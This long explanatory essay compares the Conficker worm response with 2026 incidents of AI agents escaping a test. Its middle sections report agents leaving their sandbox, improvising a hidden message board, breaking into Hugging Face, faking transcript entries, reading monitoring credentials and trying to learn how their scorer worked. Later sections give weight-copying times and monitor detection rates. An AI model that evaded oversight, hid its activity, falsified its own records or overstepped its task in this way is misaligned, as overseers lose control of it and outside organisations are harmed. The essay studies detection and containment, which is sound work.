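At first a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the company asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, for financial relief on 28 January 2009. Six days later ICANN met Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and the registries for .com, .org and three other suffixes. ICANN waived its fees, and the registries began to block the names. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block names ending in .cn, though the group had worried that they might not cooperate.

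On 12 February the coalition announced itself as the Conficker Working Group. It already controlled every domain name the worm would use for the next ten days. Four days later a new version of the worm appeared that could receive updates without contacting any of those names. By early March another version had appeared, Conficker C, which from 1 April would choose from 50,000 names a day under more than 100 suffixes, most of them belonging to individual countries.

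The coalition had less than three weeks to persuade all these registries to help. ICANN had never tried to reach every national registry in an emergency, and some of its contact details were out of date. Some registries refused to block names without a court order, which was a problem because the list changed every day. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually took part.

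Some domain names on the lists already had owners. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers were due to contact it on 13 March. The airline redirected it to a sinkhole in time. The coalition checked other such sites and took down those it could not verify as legitimate. A few owners complained and soon got their sites back, but the coalition was a group of volunteers, and no court or regulator was involved.

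### Why 50,000 names are harder to block than 250

The coalition had to block every name because the controllers needed only one. If it overlooked one name in 10,000, then with 250 names a day it would have a 97.5 per cent chance of blocking them all on a given day and a 47 per cent chance of doing so for a whole month. With 50,000 names a day, its chance of blocking them all on a given day would be 0.7 per cent. The same calculation applies to removing copies, with infected computers instead of names. The coalition had some room for error, because an overlooked name does harm only if the controllers register it before anyone notices.

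But on 10 and 17 March it failed to register two domain names, and the controllers used them to upgrade more computers to Conficker C. In all, nearly a million computers received the new version.

On 1 April the coalition blocked every name and nothing happened. But computers infected with Conficker C could also pass files directly to one another, and a week later the controllers used these connections to distribute a spam program and fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software. In 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind it, which had made $72 million.

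The coalition's members considered keeping the controllers from using the worm their greatest success. This seems right for the first two versions, which infected several million computers, but not for Conficker C, because blocking domain names did not stop its updates. It is also impossible to tell how much the blocking achieved by itself. The Rendon Group notes that the worm's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", and publicity may have frightened the author off.

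Blocking also had to continue indefinitely. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. It ran out of money after about two weeks, and the controllers took the network back. The Conficker coalition lasted longer because the registries charged it little or nothing, but it needed a lot of labour. About 300 people were on its mailing list by late March 2009. Many worked on the problem at night and at weekends on top of other jobs, and several described burnout. Some national registries later stopped blocking names for Conficker C, partly because of the cost.

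### Counting the infected computers

The sinkholes also gave a rough count of infected computers, since most contacted one about once a day. But the logs recorded internet addresses, which don't match computers one to one. In Germany a household's address typically changed every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week's records. In the Netherlands an address could stay the same for months. Counting addresses can also give too low a number, because many computers may share one. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their analysis because its internet providers used shared addresses on a large scale.

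The sinkholes recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, but estimates of the number of computers infected at one time were mostly between 5 and 15 million. To compare countries, Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses that appeared in an average hour. Few computers change address within an hour, so this method largely avoids counting them twice. It misses infected computers that are switched off or silent at the time, so it is better for measuring a decline than for estimating a total.

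### Why the infections lasted

The coalition was in daily contact with millions of copies of the worm but could not order them to delete themselves, because Conficker accepted only instructions digitally signed with a key that only its controllers had. The controllers could remove software from many computers at once, and they set the version that delivered the fake antivirus program to uninstall itself on 3 May 2009, leaving Conficker C behind.

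Everyone else had to clean the computers one at a time, and the owners seldom knew they needed to. Unlike the Morris worm, Conficker used little of a computer's capacity. It switched off automatic updates and blocked the websites of antivirus companies. It also spread on USB drives, so people who had saved their files to one before cleaning a computer could infect it again. Many owners of counterfeit copies of Windows did not install updates. One member of the coalition called its cleanup efforts an "absolute failure".

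Asghari and colleagues followed the worm in 62 countries until September 2014. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, a rate that halves the number about every year and a half. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn and assist customers with infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries than elsewhere, though there were too few such countries to rule out a modest effect. The German and Dutch centres had passed on the Conficker data, so the providers may not have acted on it.

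They may have thought it pointless to pay for removing a worm that could no longer receive orders. If so, the coalition's success in cutting off the worm made people less willing to remove it. The infected computers were still at risk, because a machine open to one worm is often open to others. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more serious program, also appeared in records of Conficker infections.

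### What the copies depend on

The coalition could cut off the first versions of Conficker from their controllers because a few registries controlled the domain names the worm depended on. Blocking those 250 names took the same work however many computers were infected. The coalition could not remove the worm, because the copies were scattered among millions of owners. Conficker's controllers responded first by giving the copies a way to receive updates without the names, and then by adding many more names and registries.

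The effect of cutting off the copies also depends on what they lose. The submarine B-59 had to surface because it could not recharge its batteries under water. Conficker's copies needed their controllers only for new orders. The owners of the infected computers supplied electricity and an internet connection, so the copies continued to run and spread after the coalition had cut them off from their controllers.

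An AI agent is much easier to cut off than a worm as long as its model runs only on the developer's servers. Cutting it off is harder once a copy of the model weights is on somebody else's hardware, and some models have already copied themselves in controlled tests.

Such a copy would need far more computing resources than Conficker did. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up a terabyte. Holding it in memory would require 13 specialised processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, one copy would cost about $19,000 a month to run. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 22 hours, compared with about a sixtieth of a second for a 200-kilobyte worm.

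These requirements keep b low in the formula. Each new copy must find suitable hardware and somebody to pay for it, or use stolen accounts whose owners may notice the bill. Pursuers could ask a limited number of data centre operators to look for copies, instead of millions of households. This advantage shrinks for smaller models that can run on one ordinary computer, and it depends on the operators knowing who their customers are.

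In other ways an AI model could be harder to contain than Conficker. A worm that receives no orders only keeps spreading, but a capable model could choose its own next steps, so separating it from its developer would not make it harmless. People had to write each new version of Conficker, and they could still respond to the coalition within days. A model that lost one supplier of processors might look for another at once, so its pursuers would have to cut off every supplier it could reach.

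## Incident reports on AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's own processors, and nobody has reported a copy of their model weights anywhere else. OpenAI could therefore stop them all without finding out what each one was doing. But first it had to realise that they had escaped, which took far longer than the attack.

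The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capability. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and was supposed to work alone, but all of them could fetch software from the same internal service. Most of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

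### Sightings that nobody connected

The trouble began in training two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note on the shared service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. On 26 May agents got past the block on internet access. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access.

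On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff also knew where the agents were running, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run and left the agents alone.

A week later the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the service. Users had noticed the Morris worm in 1988 for a similar reason. The people who repaired the service found an account and software that agents had installed, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. It revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although one team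 had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June.

Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they started a new board, even though the old one had been wiped. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

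| Date | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees part of the activity | 14 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents; the run continues | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 54 |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems | 60 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 62 |
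| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | 68 |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | 69 |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report the related workloads shut down | 72 |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | 78 |

The detection lag depends on which boundary crossing it is measured from, because these agents, unlike an escaped prisoner, crossed several boundaries on different days. Someone at OpenAI saw part of the activity two weeks after the first message. The alert that made the company stop the test came 68 days after that message and eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

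Even a one-day lag would have been too long to protect Hugging Face, because the agents went from running commands on one machine there to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began to stop the runs five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03 UTC. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool.

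OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which would be about nine days sooner than the alert it acted on. These monitors check an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a task. They existed before July, but OpenAI had not applied them to this test. The estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring of these behaviours after studying this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert on 27 June.

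OpenAI could have started by watching the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had solved before the incident. They were little more than a fifth of the 898 tasks but made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. Search planners likewise send most of their effort to the places where the target is most likely to be.

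### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face detected the agents' break-in without help from OpenAI. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, picked it up from a combination of signals. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company cut off access on 13 July, two days after the agents got into its production systems. Those two days included a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. This suggests that weekend cover was one reason for the delay.

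The investigators then had to work out what the agents had done. They recovered many of the agents' logs from a rented sandbox that the agents had used as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all.

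The investigators first tried commercial AI models for this job, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. The job took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

By then Hugging Face knew a lot about what had happened, but not whose agents had done it. In its disclosure on 16 July, it said it did not know which model was responsible. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unnamed "AI agent framework". OpenAI, which owned the agents, says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

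On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because they had been used in the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

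The server name was probably the best evidence of whose agents they were. The login they used to get into the outside account was weaker evidence, because it had leaked onto the public internet and a second intruder could have found it there or got it from another intruder. But it is very unlikely that an unrelated intruder would have used the same login and account and also left traces of OpenAI's internal systems.

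OpenAI made this connection only because its agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on the company's network that was unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Counting the agents

Hundreds of agents were involved in the intrusion at Hugging Face, but to the company they looked like one, and its reconstruction refers to "the agent" throughout. Three outside researchers counted them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI let the researchers work at its offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

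Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents on the board sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board soon joined.

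The researchers also disagreed with the first accounts of the agents' goal. Hugging Face had concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test answers, and OpenAI (2026) said the same in its first statement. But many agents already had a way to produce the required answers. Their chains of thought show that they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and that they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results. Pursuers who know an evader's goal can guess where it will go next, but Hugging Face could not learn the agents' goal from their actions.

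The count is based on the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The totals of 1,200 and 700 are therefore unlikely to be far off.

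Their account of the agents' reasoning is less certain, because three people could not read all the transcripts, which often ran to millions of words or word fragments each. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

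About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained at least one false entry, because the agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Those the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but a careful forgery would have been harder to find. A pursuer who relies on an agent's own records needs a second set that the agent cannot change.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It could also remove non-public information, though the researchers say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their wording, though they stand by their findings.

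The investigation did not cover the sightings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI is therefore the main source for most of the dates needed to calculate its own detection lag.

### What stopped them

Hugging Face had no way to shut the agents down, so it closed the route they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Because the agents shared what they stole, each step worked against all 700 at once. The people fighting Conficker, by contrast, had to clean millions of computers one by one.

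Chance may have helped stop the attack, which was already losing strength when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of every agent that Wijk and colleagues identified as a main coordinator. The researchers do not know why so many runs ended then.

OpenAI could go further because it owned the hardware. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages and blocked the test from running. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every workload that used a model from the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Four days later it found and shut down one more *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model from one stage of its training.

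The last checkpoint had been handling little traffic, and OpenAI does not link it to the attack. But the company took ten days after the alert to find it, even though it was on the company's own machines. A developer can shut down only the copies it knows about, and it may have many versions of a model running for different teams.

Stopping one group of agents also did not remove what it had left behind, just as catching a fugitive does not remove hidden supplies that another fugitive could use. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys that earlier agents had stored on OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access.

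The agents had also reached some of the systems their pursuers depended on, including the monitoring tool's credentials. There is no report that they used this access to disable the monitoring or prevent a shutdown, and their chains of thought were mostly about passing the test. An agent trying to stay free would have had more reason to do so.

### Longer lags in quieter cases

Other cases from 2026 took months to become known. In June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The developer learned of it in August and the government in September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations in incidents going back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. OpenAI had another case on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot and the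 company stopped the run.

| Case | When the agents acted | Who knew, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July | About 2 days |
| | | OpenAI on 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | June | The developer in August | 1 to 3 months |
| | | The government in September | 2 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | The public on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
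| Google | May | The public in September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI's second case | 20 September | The public by 25 September | 5 days at most |

The lags for Anthropic and Google are upper limits on how long detection took, because a company may know about an incident for weeks before disclosing it. In the Medicare case, where detection can be distinguished from disclosure, the developer took at least a month to find out, and the portal's owner found out even later.

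Hugging Face probably noticed its intruders sooner because hundreds of agents were generating so much activity. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case noticed nothing themselves. A single agent that logs in once with a valid password leaves very little evidence, and its developer may have the only record of it.

The probing of Epoch AI's website in October and the unused email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November did less damage.

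The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a live internet connection in 122 test runs. A test of that size may miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in one run in 100, then 122 independent runs have a 71 per cent chance of showing it at least once. If it does so in one run in 1,000, the chance falls to 11 per cent. A developer that starts 20,000 agents should expect the rarer behaviour about 20 times. Separate runs also cannot show how one agent's discovery spreads to hundreds of others, as it did at OpenAI.

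### A warning or a lapse in security

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Cotra also reads it as a warning about losing control of AI systems. On this view, the important fact is that nobody told the agents to attack anyone. Many wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined it, while a few refused. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that hardly anyone seemed ready to face what this implied.

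Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* adds a historical argument. Sceptics used to say that AI would become dangerous only if companies could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which they later did by ordinary means. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the next step just because it sounds fantastic, but it doesn't show that it will happen.

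The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade see plain negligence in security, and the timeline strongly supports them. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared password to a shared service, saw them misuse it in May and June, and restarted the test two days after finding that they had taken control of it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the similar point that the remedies are mostly old, such as isolating untrusted code and giving each login as little access as possible. It describes only the attacker's speed and independence as new.

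Some critics suspected that the dramatic language helped the company. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the US anti-hacking law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of the lab. Hutchins said one difficulty is that the law covers people who knowingly break into a system, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone.

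Others wanted more information before they judged. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The company published it on 26 August, 36 days after first admitting its part in the attack.

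Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. An ordinary program in the same badly secured sandbox would have stayed there. Misra and Guerrero-Saade's side could reply that OpenAI was responsible for this too, since it had trained the research model to be unusually persistent, gave it tasks that were probably impossible and sometimes rewarded it for cheating. OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If that reduction applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part.

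People disagree about whether better security would be enough. If carelessness was the whole problem, incidents should become rare once companies isolate their agents properly. OpenAI's incident on 20 September is some evidence against this view, because it happened two months after the company had started to tighten its defences, but another mistake could also explain it. The British tests are harder to blame on a faulty barrier, because the agents sent malicious files to strangers over a connection the institute had opened itself.

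## Tests, exercises and proposals for stopping an AI agent at large

The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have stopped without OpenAI's processors. To keep going on its own, an agent would have to get hold of its model weights, find hardware to run them on, pay for it and avoid being noticed. Nobody has publicly reported an agent that did all this outside a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute separately tests the skills a model would need to copy itself, in controlled settings. The best models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. When the institute published its test set, RepliBench, in April 2025, the strongest model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given ten attempts at a task, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but in only nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Models could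 rent computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because a model with a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts has only about a 7 per cent chance of passing on any single one. Failures have no consequences in a laboratory, but on a real network a rejected payment or failed login may alert somebody. The institute cautions that success in a controlled setting does not mean a model could do the same in real conditions.

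An agent also has to use these skills in sequence. If an escape takes four steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all four is one in 160,000. If the chance of success at each step rises to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all four rises to 13 per cent. A twelvefold improvement in each skill therefore makes the whole escape about 20,000 times as likely, so a low success rate for complete escapes can rise very suddenly.

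Tests of the whole sequence usually leave out the hard parts. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that one openly available model copied itself in 50 per cent of trials and another in 90 per cent. Both models started on a computer that already held their weights and had the hardware to run them, so they did not have to steal or pay for anything.

### How long the weights take to copy

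A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Sending that file takes 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours, at 1 gigabit a second, and about 9.7 days at 10 megabits a second.

A developer can gain time to notice a theft of the weights by capping outgoing traffic from the computers that hold them. Suppose an inspector checks the traffic once a day, and each check has an even chance of revealing a theft in progress.

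| Cap on outgoing traffic | Time to copy the weights | Chance that a daily inspection notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes | 0.5% |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 5% |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours | 49% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting the transfer. If the thief has disguised the transfer as ordinary traffic, later inspections may miss it for the same reason the first did. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the copying times but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

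A cap need not interfere much with normal service, because text takes up little space. At 200 bytes a second per user, faster than most people read, 10 megabits a second can serve about 6,000 users at once. A company with millions of users would need many such connections, and a thief who could send pieces of the file through ten of them would finish in a day. The cap therefore has to cover all data leaving the machines with access to the weights.

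Even nine days may be too short. The alert that made OpenAI stop its test came 68 days after the agents' first message. Making the copying last that long would require a cap of 1.4 megabits a second.

### Stopping the run

As long as the agent's only copy is on the developer's machines, stopping the run is the fastest and narrowest response. The developer has to know which run is responsible, and somebody has to be willing to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew where the agents were running and let them continue.

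OpenAI has since made pausing the default when nobody reaches a decision, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor reads the agents' chains of thought and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Half an hour gives a person little time to understand an unfamiliar transcript, but in that time a program could send about a fifth of the weights in the example over an uncapped 1-gigabit connection. OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the wait for a person, but nobody would be there to recognise a false alarm, and most alarms may be false when misconduct is rare. An unnecessary pause during an internal test only delays research, but if customers were using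 the model, they would also lose the service.

The 30-minute rule also depends on the monitor raising an alarm. For a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic reports that the monitor caught 50 per cent of malicious behaviour, which seems to count an attack as caught if it was detected in any of the ten trials. The monitor may get only one chance to catch a real attack, and the same results imply a detection rate of between 23 and 47 per cent in a single trial.

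These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate for clumsy ones may be much higher. But METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

### Closing the account

A developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's hardware. If the copy is on a rented machine, the cloud provider can close the account within minutes of identifying it, but identifying it may take far longer. If the agent is using a customer's stolen login, closing the account also cuts off the customer.

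In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers of large-scale computing should verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Such checks make it harder for an agent to open an account under an invented name, a task models did poorly on in the British tests. They do little against an agent that takes over a genuine account or has a human accomplice who rents the machines.

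The order's small size is another problem. Proposals for customer checks mainly target the training of new frontier models, which takes thousands of specialised processors. Running one copy of the model in the example takes only about 14. A threshold low enough to cover that order would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

Providers could also check visitors for an agent identifier, which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024. It would tell a website or bank that a visitor is an AI agent and help it find out who is responsible. If OpenAI's agents had shown one, Hugging Face could have telephoned OpenAI on 13 July instead of waiting a week to learn whose agents they were. But an agent that breaks in with a stolen login doesn't have to show its identifier, and a missing identifier wouldn't look suspicious because human visitors don't have one either.

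Salesforce's MuleSoft already offers companies an "Agent Kill Switch" for agents they run themselves. An operator can halt one request, a session, an agent or the customer's whole account, and the product blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios quotes the vendor as saying that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product controls, but not for a password the agent found elsewhere, such as the leaked one OpenAI's agents used.

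### Government orders

A developer may not want to shut down a profitable model because of an ambiguous alert. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the developer to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

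The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

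A covered incident can be unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. It can also be interference with a shutdown order, concealment from a monitor, or pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable". It would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

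According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, no official would have a button to press or direct access to a developer's servers. The government would still rely on the cooperation of private companies, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The order could therefore stop a model that its developer controls, but not a stolen copy on hardware the developer doesn't know about.

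A copy could also leave before the company has to report the theft. Even at 10 megabits a second, the weights in the example would be gone five days before the reporting deadline if the company noticed the theft as it began.

The bill might not apply to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. Most of the agents also used a model that OpenAI never offered to anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this as an open question. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left that environment. A clearer text would end the exemption once a system affects anyone outside the test.

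In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He thought officials were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is strong, since the Hugging Face intruders gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. His prediction about minimum standards is harder to judge, because no comparable law has been in force long enough to show its effects.

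A shutdown could also do damage if hospitals or electric utilities had come to depend on the model. The bill requires the department, when it writes the rules, to consider this risk and whether companies should have to be able to switch such services to a backup or an earlier version. Its milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, could limit the damage. They would be better suited to a model that gives some users dangerous answers than to one that is copying itself.

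Before any order, the Secretary must decide that an incident has happened. The Secretary's television remarks about a superintelligence during the November outages show how a rumour could influence that decision. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had investigated the outages. The duty to consult the Director could prevent an order based on a rumour, but it would also take time in a real emergency.

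Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports bipartisan interest in several areas of AI law but describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary.

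The bill's thresholds would partly fill a gap that Somani, Friedman and colleagues identified a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting, track computing resources and protect whistleblowers. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Most of their proposals therefore concern the period before an escape or just after it.

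### Cutting the internet

If pursuers know which building a copy is in, they can disconnect it or cut the power. Copies in many unknown places are harder to stop. Vermeer (2025) examined the most drastic solutions in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a November report for the American research organisation RAND. He considered only measures that could reach the whole world and the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the AI was an imminent, catastrophic threat, so serious collateral damage might be acceptable.

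One option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The first is to disrupt routing. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and if all the largest international networks withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these networks, and most of them are probably based outside the United States. An advanced AI might also set up routes through smaller networks.

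This method could also disable the tools engineers need to restore service, as happened in a small-scale accident at Facebook in October 2021. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres, and the routes to its servers disappeared from the internet. Facebook was offline for about six hours, partly because the engineers' own tools depended on the network and they had trouble getting into the buildings.

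The second way is to shut down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Because many other computers keep copies of the records, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. People would then be unable to reach most websites, but a program that had stored the numerical addresses would not need the names, as the last version of Conficker did not.

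The third way is to disconnect the physical links. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables are active or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. He thinks disconnecting everything in time is physically impossible, because private links and satellites would remain.

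All three would only contain the AI, since a copy that loses its connection can keep running. Somebody would still have to remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

### Nuclear pulses and hunter programs

An electromagnetic pulse would act directly on the hardware. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a burst of radio energy that can reach 50,000 volts per metre. That is enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy the small components attached to it.

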